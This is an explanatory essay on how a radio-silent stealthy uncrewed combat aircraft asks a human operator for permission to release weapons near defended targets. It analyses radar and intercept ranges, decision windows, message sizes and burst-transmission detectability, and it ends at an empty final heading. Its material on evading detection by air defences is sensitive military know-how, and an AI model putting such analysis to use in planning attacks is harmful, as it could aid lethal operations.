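# Breaking Radio Silence to Request Weapons Release Near a Defended Target

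## How a radio-silent uncrewed aircraft asks to fire

A stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft is shaped to reflect little energy back to radar and, in most published concepts, flies with its transmitters off. Air forces want a person to approve its targets. Because that person is not on board, the approval has to come by radio, and the aircraft must often transmit first to report what it has found. Any transmission can reveal its position to the defenders, and the aircraft usually has nothing to report until it is near them.

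BAE Systems, the British manufacturer, showed a simple version of this exchange at the Farnborough air show in July 2016. *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*, a trade-press report published by AIN at the time, outlines the mission. The aircraft takes off, avoids other traffic by itself and sends its ground station status data in a burst transmission, a message compressed into a very short radio signal. It refuels from a crewed tanker and then goes silent. Later it detects surface-to-air missile sites and compares their positions with earlier data from an E-3 AWACS, a crewed radar aircraft. It had received that data over Link 16, the standard datalink of US and NATO aircraft (a datalink is a radio connection that lets machines exchange data directly). It then renews contact with the ground station, where a mission commander reviews the target and gives permission to attack. The strike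 should open the way for crewed Typhoon fighters with heavier weapons, which are already airborne.

This was a company demonstration on three screens, and BAE's Drew Steele, who previewed it for reporters, stressed that the details were open to debate. AIN expected the first real mission of this kind to be about 15 years away. Steele left open whether the leader of the Typhoon formation might take control of the uncrewed aircraft. The operator, who has authority to approve the strike, could be on the ground or in another cockpit. Consent is the operator's approval of a particular strike, given before the aircraft releases the weapon.

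The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *UAV Technologies and Combat Operations* (1996) outlined an uncrewed aircraft for attacking air defences that would fly 800 nautical miles, loiter for up to six hours and launch missiles only as its command authorised. In threat areas, its transmissions were to be "power managed and highly compressed". The American drone maker General Atomics has since described a similar practice in *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*. Its future aircraft would "escalate and burst-transmit only when necessary", and a fighter pilot or another commander would authorise any shot. This is marketing, but it is evidence that the concept has lasted.

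### Why stealth does not cover the radio

In the silent part of BAE's scenario, the aircraft is practising emissions control, which means deliberately limiting its radio and radar transmissions so that they do not reveal it. The official US definition, which the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* quoted in 2023, is "the selective and controlled use" of emitters to serve command and control while minimising detection by the enemy. In the U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, which uses the same definition for armoured units on the ground, soldiers adjust their emissions to the threat and the mission's needs. Because the definition covers selective transmission as well as silence, BAE's aircraft was also practising emissions control when it sent its burst before refuelling.

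Kostis (2025), in *The Future of Stealth Military Doctrine*, divides stealth into a passive side and an active side. The passive side, which is what people usually mean by stealth, mostly involves reducing radar cross-section, a measure of how much of a radar's energy the aircraft sends back to the radar. Designers reduce it with shapes that deflect the energy elsewhere and materials that absorb it. The active side concerns the aircraft's own emissions, which these shapes and materials do not reduce.

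A radar detects an aircraft by illuminating it and receiving the echo. The echo's strength is proportional to the aircraft's radar cross-section and falls with the fourth power of distance, because the energy spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. Suppose designers cut the radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000. A given radar would then detect the aircraft at a tenth of the former range, since the fourth root of 10,000 is ten. When the aircraft transmits, however, its signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance, and its strength doesn't depend on radar cross-section. A defender with a suitable receiver can therefore pick up a stealthy aircraft as easily as an airliner sending the same signal through the same antenna. Engineers call detection by an unintended receiver an intercept.

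In *AFMC team works to improve communication between new fighters, bomber*, Paone quotes Mike Therrien, then head of a US Air Force division for airborne networking. Therrien asked why anyone would have stealth and use voice radio inside a defended area: "As soon as I talk, I give myself away."

Therrien's remark was about voice, and his team was working on a datalink that would be harder to detect. Ordinary datalinks are little better than voice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other* (2018), enemy signals intelligence can easily pick up Link 16, which is why the two American stealth fighters each have a special link of their own. Those links make an intercept less likely, but the aircraft still radiates when it uses them. At the time, the F-22 could receive Link 16 but not transmit on it, a restriction that makes some sense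 because receiving gives an enemy practically nothing to detect. BAE's aircraft could take in the AWACS data and stay hidden, and it can listen for an answer in the same way, but it risks exposure when it transmits its request.

Even perfect radio silence removes only one way of finding an aircraft. Kostis points out that any aircraft will show up on radar once it comes close enough, whatever its cross-section.

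### From silent approach to release

BAE's display passed quickly over the exchange itself. Spelled out, and with some generalisation from the published concepts, the steps come in this order:

1. Silent approach. The aircraft follows its planned route with its transmitters off and its receivers on.
2. Search. It looks for targets, preferably with sensors that emit nothing, such as infrared cameras or receivers tuned to enemy radars. In the Advisory Board's 1996 design a second uncrewed aircraft did most of the looking and passed on the coordinates.
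3. Identification. Onboard software compares what the sensors have picked up with stored criteria and earlier intelligence. The decision window opens here. It is the time between identifying the target and the last moment at which the weapon can usefully be released.
4. Request. At a place on the route called the request point, the aircraft transmits what the operator needs for a decision. That could be a position and a target type, or an image, as in BAE's flight trials of its Taranis demonstrator.
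5. Review. The operator examines the request alongside whatever else is known about the area.
6. Reply. The answer travels back. Reply latency is the time from the start of the request to the arrival of a usable answer, and it has to fit into what remains of the decision window.
7. Release or abort. The aircraft fires, or an abort rule (a preset condition for giving up or postponing the attack) takes effect.

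Conventional targeting has a similar chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the handling of an emerging target into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means establishing what the target is and exactly where it is. It adds that an aircraft that can both detect and attack a target, such as an armed remotely piloted aircraft, may get through the chain without a lengthy approval process. But the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft normally watches its video throughout the mission, so by the time a decision is due they have seen everything the aircraft has seen. The operator of a silent aircraft has to judge from one message, with either no earlier information or intelligence that is hours old.

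That judgement is easy to confuse with two other steps that must happen before a weapon leaves the aircraft. Confirming the target establishes what the object is and whether it is a proper thing to attack. Arming readies the weapon and its release circuits so that a release command will work. Consent applies at the next step, clearing the release, which gives permission to issue that command.

US doctrine divides confirmation into positive identification and validation. Positive identification relies on the target's observable characteristics, such as its appearance and the signals it emits. Validation means checking whether the strike still serves the commander's objectives, whether the rules of engagement allow it, whether the target's location is accurate, and how the strike would affect other friendly operations. An aircraft with good sensors and software might handle much of the identification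 alone, but validation is harder because some of the facts lie outside its view. In a hypothetical case, its cameras may correctly show a missile launcher but not a friendly patrol that moved behind the next ridge an hour ago. An operator can therefore accept the aircraft's identification of the target and still refuse the request to fire.

Arming involves no such judgement. A fighter pilot typically sets a master arm switch before the attack and presses the release later, and an uncrewed aircraft could likewise arm its weapon while it waits for an answer, if its designers and commanders allowed that. The armed weapon must stay on the aircraft until the command comes, and the command must work when it does. The US Air Force ran checks of this kind for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters. According to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire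 test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, testers first flew inert weapons, then verified in simulation that the aircraft carried out operator commands to the weapon precisely, and only then moved on to a live shot in 2026. These checks don't show whether an operator can judge a target well from one short message.

### Why planners cannot settle every approval before take-off

For many targets, commanders can avoid the radio call by deciding everything before takeoff. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, authority to engage passes to the operators carrying out the missions once the joint force commander has approved those missions on an air tasking order, the schedule for a day's flying. The crew of a bomber then has the authority to find the planned target, check it, attack it and fly home without transmitting.

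An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to hold the authority to release weapons. This hardly matters for a fixed and well-known target, because a commander can approve a strike on a particular bunker the day before, and the aircraft then does roughly what a cruise missile does.

The problem arises with targets that planners did not know about or that have changed since they planned the mission. Planning cycles in most parts of a US joint force take roughly 72 to 96 hours. The doctrine calls the handling of targets that fit into such a plan deliberate targeting. Handling those identified too late for the plan is called dynamic targeting, and it may have to be finished within minutes. The distinction depends on timing, and the doctrine explicitly warns against treating it as one between stationary and moving targets. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building can be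 discovered in the middle of a mission. Even a bridge on the planned list may become urgent if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected. Whether the silent aircraft can rely on an earlier approval depends on what the person who gave it knew at the time and whether that is still true.

BAE's missile sites fall somewhere in between, because earlier data from the AWACS meant they were not a complete surprise. AIN does not report whether the old and new positions agreed. If they did, the commander mainly had to decide whether there was a reason to spare the sites. Arguably, the commander should have approved the strike before take-off, on condition that the aircraft found the sites where it expected them, so that it would not have to transmit a request. If the launchers had moved, approval for the old coordinates would have been useless, and the aircraft would have had a much stronger reason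 to ask.

Even when a target is in the right place, it may still need to be confirmed or the aim corrected. The 1996 Advisory Board kept open the option of adding an imaging sensor to its design for both purposes. Its aircraft was to receive coordinates from other sensors that located radar emissions. Those emissions lead to an antenna, but the electronics van the antenna depends on may be parked some distance away.

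Planners can instead approve a class of targets in advance, such as any launcher of a given type inside a given area between given hours. The same Advisory Board expected that in what it called the far term, 2015 to 2025, uncrewed aircraft would both locate and attack targets inside "kill boxes", areas set aside for autonomous operation. Advance approval removes the need to transmit, but the person approves only a description. The aircraft's software then decides which targets fit it, a judgement that the request was supposed to bring to a person.

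When the aircraft requests permission to fire, commanders must have decided beforehand how it should treat silence from the operator. Silence prevents a strike under a consent rule, which requires the operator's approval, but allows one under a veto rule, which lets the aircraft fire unless the operator objects. A veto rule alone does not remove the need to transmit, because the operator must know about a target to object to it.

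The U.S. Air Force requires human consent for weapons release by its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which "will not autonomously employ weapons". The decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator, but the policy leaves open how specific that decision must be and how long before release the operator may make it. In 1996, the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board was more willing to make exceptions. It thought a person might keep release authority in normal circumstances, but that an automatic system might need it to shoot down a ballistic missile while its motor was still burning, because a human could not respond in time.

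## Why the request comes when the aircraft is most exposed

An operator cannot judge a mobile target until it has been identified, so the request cannot come before then. The danger at that point depends on how far away the defenders' radars can detect the aircraft and how far away the aircraft can recognise its target. Stealth shortens the radars' detection range but does not extend the range of the aircraft's own sensors, so the aircraft may still have to fly well into the defended area before it can identify the target.

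### How far stealth shrinks the defended area

Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, detection range depends on the fourth root of radar cross-section. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation*, a course text, writes the relation as:

R = K × σ^(1/4)

R is the maximum detection range, σ is the radar cross-section, and K is a constant that covers the radar's power, antennas, wavelength and sensitivity. In the Academy's example, cutting a target's cross-section from one square metre to a thousandth of that reduces the detection range from 472 km to about 84 km, a factor of only 5.6. The defender likewise needs 16 times the power to double a radar's range.

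Suppose a radar beside the target would detect an ordinary strike aircraft at 300 km. It would detect an aircraft with a radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller at only 30 km. Because area is proportional to the square of the radius, the radar would cover a hundredth of the area against the second aircraft. This would open gaps between neighbouring radars, and planners could route the aircraft through them.

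A route through gaps in the defences doesn't protect an aircraft at the end of its flight if the target itself is within missile range. Rebecca Grant described simulations of both situations in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999). When an aircraft with all-round stealth skirted the known missile sites on its way to an isolated target, the defenders' radars tracked it well enough for a missile shot only once. Against a capital city with overlapping defences, the same type of aircraft flying high was open to such shots for about eight minutes, compared with 29 for a conventional aircraft, and only when it was very near the target. Stealth had removed most of the danger on the way in, but the remaining danger was near the target, where a request for weapons release would come. The simulations used hypothetical radar signatures and counted opportunities to shoot, without estimating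 how many aircraft would be shot down.

In *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed seven studies of speed and stealth. It concluded that better stealth reduces the area a missile site can defend, but that low signature "does not guarantee survivability". An aircraft's chances of survival also drop steeply the longer it loiters in the defended area, so waiting there for an answer adds to the danger.

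### Why identification comes late

Noticing an object takes much less detail than identifying it. For illustration, if each pixel of an infrared camera covers one centimetre at a distance of one kilometre, a missile launcher ten metres long spans ten pixels at 100 km and 25 pixels at 40 km. Ten pixels might be enough to show a large vehicle, but telling a launcher from a lorry of the same length would probably take more. Hills and buildings can also hide the vehicle until the aircraft is close or at the right angle.

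Cloud can block the camera's view at any distance. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the flight path into a picture of the ground, works in any weather, but the aircraft has to transmit to use it. Software is also worse at interpreting these pictures than its best scores suggest. Networks now score about 99% on the benchmark that researchers have used for more than 25 years. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), researchers removed the vehicles from a newer collection of images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. Their network still gave the right answer 63.3% of the time, using only the background. When they tested on a different scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. Software that relies on the background could do badly on a launcher that has moved somewhere new. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*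 (2025), a review, adds other conditions that a reliable system would have to handle, including changes of pose, moving parts, partly hidden vehicles and jamming.

Enemies also hide their launchers. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported hitting about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. According to GulfLINK, a US Defense Department site that cites the Air Force's survey of the war, most, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* reports that infrared sensors could not distinguish launchers from regular trucks. A declassified study held by the National Security Archive attributes the false targets partly to decoys and partly to Iraq's habit of operating launchers in areas with many other vehicles.

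These crews were close to the target and looking at their own displays, and they still got it wrong. Sensors are much better than they were in 1991, but the case is a reason not to assume that an aircraft will have a firm identification to send as soon as it detects something.

When a target can move, the area to search grows quickly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, a Scud launcher could drive five miles from its launch site in ten minutes, which left an aircraft with about 78 square miles to search. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* concluded that intelligence had to narrow that area before tactical aircraft could search it effectively. Newer missiles can be quicker to use. For example, Iran can keep its Kheibar Shekan missiles fuelled and load them onto trucks quickly, according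 to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran using cheap, accurate missiles to evade Middle East's air defenses*. Air defences move too, and the National Research Council thought it safe to assume that planners might not know where some threats were until the aircraft was over hostile territory.

### What else makes the aircraft easier to detect

The 30 km circle applies to an aircraft that flies straight at the radar with its sensors passive and its weapons bay doors closed. An attack changes most of these conditions within a few minutes.

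An aircraft that has been hiding behind the horizon may have to climb to see its target. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Radio Detection And Ranging (RADAR) 1* gives the usual approximation for the greatest distance at which a radar has a line of sight to an aircraft:

distance = √(2 × radar height) + √(2 × aircraft height)

With heights in feet, the distance comes out in miles. An aircraft at 200 feet contributes 20 miles, or 32 km, so over flat ground it could not see a launcher 40 km away. At 800 feet it contributes 40 miles and can see the launcher, but every radar on the ground has a line of sight to it from 20 miles farther off. Kostis describes crewed aircraft that rise briefly into view and then drop back below the radars' line of sight. An uncrewed aircraft could do the same, though it might have to stay up longer, or climb again, if its radio needs a line of sight to a relay. An aircraft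 that cruises at high altitude does not need to climb. It is above the horizon for radars hundreds of kilometres away throughout the approach, so it relies on its small radar cross-section to avoid detection.

If passive sensors can't confirm the target, the aircraft can switch on its radar. The National Research Council wanted better active sensors for future strike aircraft but warned that an enemy could intercept their signals and use them to detect and track the aircraft. An aircraft that uses its radar to confirm a target therefore risks detection even before it sends a request to release weapons.

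When the aircraft turns, the radar illuminates a different side of it. In Grant's simplified model, a true stealth aircraft has a radar cross-section 15 decibels smaller from the front and rear than from the side, a factor of about 32. By the fourth-root relation, a radar would detect it from the side at 2.4 times the distance, and the illustrative circle would grow from 30 km to about 71 km. Actual signatures are more irregular. Abdullah and Miao (2026) studied the B-2 bomber at one radar frequency in *Mapping Radar Cross-Section Hotspots with Statistical Characterization & Detection Probability Analysis* and also found that its cross-section depends strongly on viewing angle.

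Control surfaces add to the effect of the turn. *Hybrid Deflection of Spoiler Influencing Radar Cross-Section of Tailless Fighter* (Zhou and Huang, 2021) simulated spoilers, panels on top of the wing that help steer aircraft without tails. With the radar 10 degrees off the aircraft's horizontal plane, raising one spoiler from 30 degrees to upright increased the average cross-section by a little over half, which would lengthen the average detection range by only about 12%. The cross-section increased much more at some angles, and the spoilers did the most harm to the aircraft's low signature near the nose and tail, where designers work hardest to reduce it.

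A turn can also help. *Influence of stealth aircraft dynamic RCS peak on radar detection probability* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) indicates that the time an aircraft spends showing a radar the angles that reflect most strongly matters most, and that a well-chosen turn can greatly shorten it. This works best when the planner knows where the radars are. An aircraft that turns towards a target it has only just found may have fewer good options.

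Stealth aircraft carry their weapons inside, so the aircraft must then open its bay doors to release one. Aviation Week lists weapons bays, along with sensors and communications, among the features that a signature engineer would rather leave out. Paddy Bourne, BAE's chief engineer for uncrewed combat aircraft, said that open doors, holes and vents "all need to be perfectly controlled", according to a FlightGlobal article about Taranis. Published numbers are scarce, but StrategyPage (2000), a military news site, put the increase in radar return with the bay doors open at "a factor in the hundreds". As a rough guide, a factor of 100 multiplies detection range by 3.2 and a factor of 300 by 4.2, so the 30 km circle would briefly grow to 95 to 125 km for a radar with a view into the bay. Boeing's design for the Joint Strike Fighter had bays that opened sideways, so that the pilot could keep the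 closed side towards the radar.

Accounts of how Yugoslav forces shot down an American F-117 over Serbia in March 1999 conflict, so the loss is poor evidence about the danger of open weapons-bay doors, although people often cite it as proof. Sandboxx's *F-35 pilot explains how an F-117 was shot down in 1999* says the missile crew found the aircraft on their third attempt, as it released its bombs with the doors open. The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) says the missile hit the aircraft on its way back to base, when the doors would normally have been shut. It also cites the soldier who fired the missiles as putting the first detection at 50 to 60 km.

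Some of these exposures come before the request and others after it. The climb and the radar look come first because they produce the evidence the operator needs. The bay doors can stay shut until the operator agrees, so a slow answer need not keep them open longer.

### How long the decision window lasts

For an aircraft flying straight at its target, a simple formula gives the length of the decision window:

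decision window = (identification range − last release range) ÷ speed

The last release range is the closest the aircraft can come to the target and still usefully release its weapon. This range may depend on the weapon, since a bomb released too late cannot steer onto the target. Planners may also set it farther out to keep the aircraft from getting any closer to the defences.

In an illustrative case, an aircraft identifies its target at 40 km, must release by 25 km and flies at 240 metres per second. It covers the 15 km between those points in about 62 seconds. The request, the operator's review and the reply must all fit into that time.

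If the target's own radar can detect the aircraft within 30 km, as in the earlier illustration, the aircraft spends the first 42 seconds outside that range and the last 21 inside it. If it requests release immediately, this radar can't yet detect its echo, so its radio signal may be the first clue the defenders get. If it waits for a better picture, it makes the request within the radar's range. Where several radars overlap, it may already be within range of another when it identifies the target.

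The table changes the inputs. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Identification range | Last release range | Speed | Decision window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base case | 40 km | 25 km | 240 m/s | 62 s |
| Haze shortens the camera's range | 30 km | 25 km | 240 m/s | 21 s |
| Better sensor | 60 km | 25 km | 240 m/s | 146 s |
| Slower flight | 40 km | 25 km | 180 m/s | 83 s |
| Short-range bomb | 40 km | 10 km | 240 m/s | 125 s |
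| Longer-range weapon, fired from farther out | 40 km | 35 km | 240 m/s | 21 s |
| Target data from another aircraft | 100 km | 25 km | 240 m/s | 312 s |
| Longer-range weapon and outside data | 100 km | 60 km | 240 m/s | 167 s |

Because the window depends on the difference between two distances, a small change in either has a large effect. Each extra kilometre of identification range adds about four seconds to the window. Haze that cuts that range by a quarter shortens the window by two-thirds.

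A longer-range weapon gives the operator no extra time by itself. It lets the aircraft fire as soon as the answer arrives, and planners can use the extra range to keep the aircraft farther from the defences. But if they move the last release out to 35 km while the aircraft still identifies targets at 40 km, only 21 seconds remain. If they move it beyond 40 km, the aircraft has to fire before it knows what the target is. A short-range bomb doubles the window in the table, but the aircraft has to fly to within 10 km of the target to use all of it. The National Research Council noted that such bombs bring the aircraft close to the target and so demand more of its stealth.

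Flying more slowly adds 21 seconds, but it also adds about a third to the time the aircraft spends inside every radar circle it crosses. The council's finding about loitering suggests that the extra seconds could be not worth the added exposure. Slowing down before reaching the circles is safer, but the aircraft may not have found the target by then.

A better sensor adds more time at less risk if it is passive. A more powerful radar might provide the same identification range but lose part of the benefit because its emissions can reveal the aircraft.

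The largest gain in the table comes when another aircraft identifies the target and passes on the data. The silent aircraft can receive the data without transmitting, and the operator has more than five minutes. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* also suggests dropping unattended sensors that detect passing vehicles by their vibration and then compare their sound with stored signatures. It says technology is not enough without analysis before the battle and faster control. The National Research Council also warned that outside sensors may be in use elsewhere when the strike aircraft needs them, and that their data may be late or inaccurate.

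### When the dilemma disappears

The aircraft needs to ask from inside the defences only if nobody could approve the target beforehand and no sensor outside the defences can identify it. Many attacks don't meet both conditions, so the aircraft doesn't need to make the request there.

A fixed target usually doesn't meet the first condition, because the commander can approve it before take-off. If circumstances change, the operator can broadcast a cancellation, which the aircraft can receive without transmitting. The aircraft may not need to come close either. Kostis gives the range of the JASSM-ER, an American air-launched cruise missile, as 925 km, far outside the reach of most ground defences.

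The same missile helps less against a mobile target. At an illustrative 240 metres per second, it would need about 64 minutes to fly its full range, and a launcher moving at the Scud's pace could be some 30 miles away by then. The National Research Council pointed out that a missile without a sensor for the final approach needs a known location or a datalink that can update the coordinates. A missile with a sensor that searches for the target can find the launcher by itself, but the operator then has to consent before anyone has seen the launcher in its current position, in effect approving an attack on whatever matches a description.

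A faster missile shortens the gap. At 1,800 metres per second, roughly six times the speed of sound, it would cover the 925 km in under nine minutes. The council thought that aircraft carrying missiles this fast could strike quickly from a distance and that the missiles would probably survive the defences. It also quoted an earlier Air Force study that found such weapons useful "provided that targeting information is available". If a satellite or a distant aircraft can supply that information, the request can start there too, and the strike aircraft can stay silent.

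Kostis goes further, arguing that today's stealth aircraft cannot penetrate deeply into modern air defences and should launch weapons from a distance and leave. If that is right, the dilemma will be rare for large, expensive aircraft. Kostis would instead send in small, autonomous drones that coordinate without transmitting. The drones would then find the target up close, and a commander who wanted to approve each strike would have to get an answer to them there.

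## The length, power and detectability of the request

An aircraft with a minute left in its decision window can send the operator anything from a few coded facts to a detailed picture. A more detailed message gives the operator more to judge by, but it takes longer to send and gives the defenders more radio energy to detect.

### What the operator needs to know

The operator needs the target's position and an estimate of its accuracy. The message should also give the type of target, the software's confidence in the identification and the time of the observation, since a launcher seen three minutes ago may have moved. With these facts the operator can start validating the strike, but can't check the software's identification and doesn't know what is next to the target.

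A confidence score is hard to interpret without knowing what it is based on. The network that could often name a vehicle after researchers had removed it from the picture might well produce a high score for the wrong reasons. In a scenario from GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that builds its drones, the software identifies hostile fighters partly from where they took off and how fast they are flying, and a second aircraft confirms the contact with its own sensors from another angle. An operator who knows that two sensors agree has more evidence than one who gets only "95%", and the aircraft can report the agreement in a few bits.

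A 500-bit coded report can describe a target and its surroundings in some detail. For example, a position accurate to about a metre anywhere on Earth takes 51 bits, a target type from a list of 256 takes 8, a confidence percentage takes 7, and the time of day to the second takes 17. Ten nearby objects, each with a type and a position inside a square about a kilometre wide, add 280 bits. A code that proves the message came from the aircraft might take another 128. The total is 491 bits, which leaves nine for the position error and the sensors used.

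Such a report is limited to what its designers provided for. If a school bus is parked beside the launcher and the list of types has no entry for buses, the software has to choose the nearest category or leave the bus out. In a picture, the operator can notice things nobody thought to list.

A 50-kilobyte image contains 400,000 bits, 800 times as many as the report. At one bit per pixel after compression, it is about 630 by 630 pixels. Taken from 40 km with the infrared camera from the earlier illustration, it would cover a square roughly 250 metres on each side, and a ten-metre launcher would be 25 pixels long. The aircraft could instead send only the central 100 by 100 pixels, which need 10,000 bits and cover 40 metres on each side. This lets the operator check the vehicle but shows little of its surroundings.

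In March 2004, the U.S. Air Force tested sending a radar image to a ground operator from the X-45A, an uncrewed combat demonstrator. Boeing, which built the aircraft, announced that it had sent the synthetic aperture radar image "within the operational timeline and bandwidth constraints". *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon*, an Air Force account by Davis, reports the same result. Neither account gives the size of the image, the time it took to send or the limits it had to meet, and neither mentions any attempt to intercept it. Because the image was a stored one, the test showed that the radio link worked, but not that the aircraft could find a target, photograph it and get a sound decision from the operator in the time available.

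### Burst length and transmitter power

The length of the burst is the number of bits divided by the data rate. The table gives illustrative figures for a slow link and a fast one.

| Message | Size | At 64 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coded report | 500 bits | 8 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Cropped picture | 10,000 bits | 0.16 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 50-kilobyte image | 400,000 bits | 6.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

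Real bursts are longer because the receiver needs an opening signal to lock on to and extra bits to correct errors. A 5-millisecond opening signal would make no practical difference to the time needed to send the image, but it would lengthen the 8-millisecond report by more than half.

Even on the slow link, sending the full image takes only a tenth of the 62-second window in the base case, but almost a third of a 21-second window. The operator will probably spend longer looking at the image than the aircraft spends sending it. The risk of an intercept is a stronger reason to keep the message small than the sending time.

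To read a message reliably, a receiver needs a certain amount of energy for each bit. The power that the aircraft must transmit is therefore:

power = energy per bit × number of bits ÷ burst length

To send the same number of bits in half the time, the aircraft has to double the power. A link that needs 10 watts at 64 kbit/s needs about 156 watts at 1 Mbit/s, and the total energy of the message is the same.

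It is tempting to assume that the shorter burst is harder to detect. Against a defender who is already listening on the right frequencies, that is generally wrong. The simplest detector for an unknown signal, called a radiometer, adds up all the energy it receives in a band of frequencies and compares the total with the usual noise. Woodring (1980), in *Performance of Optimum and Suboptimum Detectors for Spread Spectrum Waveforms*, a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives the power it needs. For a signal that covers a wide band or lasts a long time, the relation is:

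minimum detectable power ∝ √(bandwidth ÷ burst length)

If the aircraft halves the length of the burst and doubles the transmitted power, the minimum power that the defender's radiometer can detect rises by a factor of 1.4. The signal is then 1.4 times stronger relative to that minimum, and the defender can detect it from about 19% farther away. This assumes that the radiometer adds up energy over exactly the length of the burst, which a defender could only approximate.

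Edell (1976), in *Wideband, Noncoherent, Frequency-Hopped Waveforms and Their Hybrids in Low-Probability-of-Intercept Communications*, studied radios that jump rapidly between frequencies and came to a similar conclusion. When Edell raised the data rate to shorten the message, a radiometer found it about as easy to detect as before, because the intended receiver became more efficient and needed less energy. A detector built to look for the individual jumps did better than before. Sending each jump as a shorter, stronger pulse gained nothing either. Edell concluded that the number of bits in a message ultimately limits how well it can be hidden. The worked example spreads 300 bits, a number Edell thought reasonable for "a communicator serious about covertness", over four seconds.

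If the aircraft sends the 500-bit report over 0.4 seconds, the time the fast link needs for the whole image, it can use an eight-hundredth of the power. Because a one-way signal weakens with the square of distance, the same receiver would have to be 28 times closer to detect the report. An aircraft with little to send can therefore transmit at lower power, for less time, or some of both.

Reducing the transmitted power also shortens range more than reducing the radar cross-section. Cutting the power by a factor of 100 reduces the defender's intercept range by a factor of 10. Under the fourth-power law for echoes, the same cut in radar cross-section reduces a radar's range by a factor of only 3.2.

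The aircraft must transmit with enough power to reach the operator's receiver, which is usually farther away than the defender's. If a relay aircraft is 200 km behind, a defender's receiver is 30 km ahead, and the antenna radiates equally in both directions, the signal is 44 times stronger at the defender's receiver than at the relay.

Engineers have two main ways to make up for this. One is to spread the signal over a much wider band than the message needs, by jumping between frequencies or by mixing the message with a fast, noise-like code. The operator's receiver knows the pattern and can recombine the energy, while a defender who doesn't know it has to take in the noise of the whole band. In one of Woodring's examples, a four-second message jumps around a band two gigahertz wide. A defender who also knows how often it jumps and how long each pulse lasts needs about an eighth of the power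 that a plain radiometer needs, and could detect the message from nearly three times as far away. The advantage of spreading could therefore shrink if defenders record earlier messages or recover a radio from a crashed aircraft. But defenders never know the background noise exactly, which makes faint, widely spread signals harder to detect than the formula suggests.

The other way is to use a directional antenna, which concentrates the signal on a relay or satellite. If a defender outside the beam receives a thousandth of the power, the intercept range falls by a factor of about 32. The aircraft has to know where the relay is and keep the beam on it while manoeuvring, and the beam does not protect it from a receiver inside the beam. Antennas can also reflect radar. For Taranis's stealth trials, BAE replaced all the aircraft's antennas with versions designed to control its signature. BAE Systems'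 *Taranis UCAV Demos Stealth Capabilities In Second Phase of Flight Trials* (2014) adds that an advanced communications system let the aircraft and its commander exchange messages without revealing the aircraft's position. This is a manufacturer's claim, with no measurements to support it.

GA-ASI proposes laser links between aircraft, mainly because distant radio jammers can't disrupt them. A laser beam is also very narrow, though cloud can block it. But in the company's scenario, aircraft that lose their satellite links switch to signals "beamed in all directions" among themselves, which would give up the protection of a narrow beam where the defences are strongest.

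### Scanning receivers and repeated requests

So far we have assumed that the defender is listening on the right frequencies at the right moment. A scanning receiver often isn't, because it steps a narrow filter through a wide band and misses whatever is outside the filter. A short burst helps most against this kind of receiver.

Suppose a receiver divides a band into 100 channels and spends one millisecond on each, so it returns to each channel ten times a second. If the aircraft sends an 8-millisecond report on one channel at a random moment, the receiver has about a 9% chance of visiting that channel during the transmission. If the aircraft sends the 6-second image, the receiver visits the channel about 60 times.

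Brown's *Wide Area Spectrum Monitoring* gives a more extreme case. The receiver sweeps 40 gigahertz ten times a second, and the signal is a one-microsecond pulse repeated a thousand times a second. The receiver takes 28.6 seconds on average to catch its first pulse, and misses more than 28,000 before then.

A receiver that monitors the whole band continuously has no such gaps. It digitises all incoming signals and calculates one spectrum after another without a pause, according to a technical note from Berkeley Nucleonics, the instrument company that Brown heads. With the settings in Brown's paper, it measures the full strength of any burst longer than about 33 microseconds. The 8-millisecond report is more than 200 times longer. The company sells these receivers, but the signal processing is standard.

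The guarantee applies only to signals that are inside the band the receiver digitises at one time and strong enough to stand out from the noise. According to Brown, recording 40 gigahertz continuously would take 17 petabytes of storage a day, so the equipment has to keep only the signals that set off a trigger, and a faint burst may not set it off.

The defenders choose how sensitive to make the trigger, and Woodring relates this choice to the effort of responding to an alarm. If they send up fighters for each alarm, they can tolerate few false alarms and have to set the threshold high, so they miss more real bursts. If a radar crew only has to look more carefully in one direction, they can accept many more false alarms.

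Each further request gives the defenders another chance. If one request has a probability p of being intercepted and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one intercept in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 10% chance becomes 19% over two requests, 27% over three and 65% over ten.

Planners who multiply a single figure assume that each burst's chance of detection is independent of the others. It may not be, and the error can go either way. The 10% may reflect doubt about whether the defenders have a suitable receiver in range at all. If so, a receiver in range would catch every burst, and three requests would be no riskier than one. But a receiver crew that noticed something odd in the first burst may be watching for the second, which then carries a much higher risk than 10%.

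An aircraft might have to transmit again because its first request didn't get through, because it has found another target, or because the operator wants to see more. One sensible arrangement is to send the coded report first and a picture only if the operator asks for one. This keeps most requests short, but in doubtful cases the aircraft has to send a second, longer burst when it is closer to the target and the defenders may already be alert.

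### What an intercept gives the defenders

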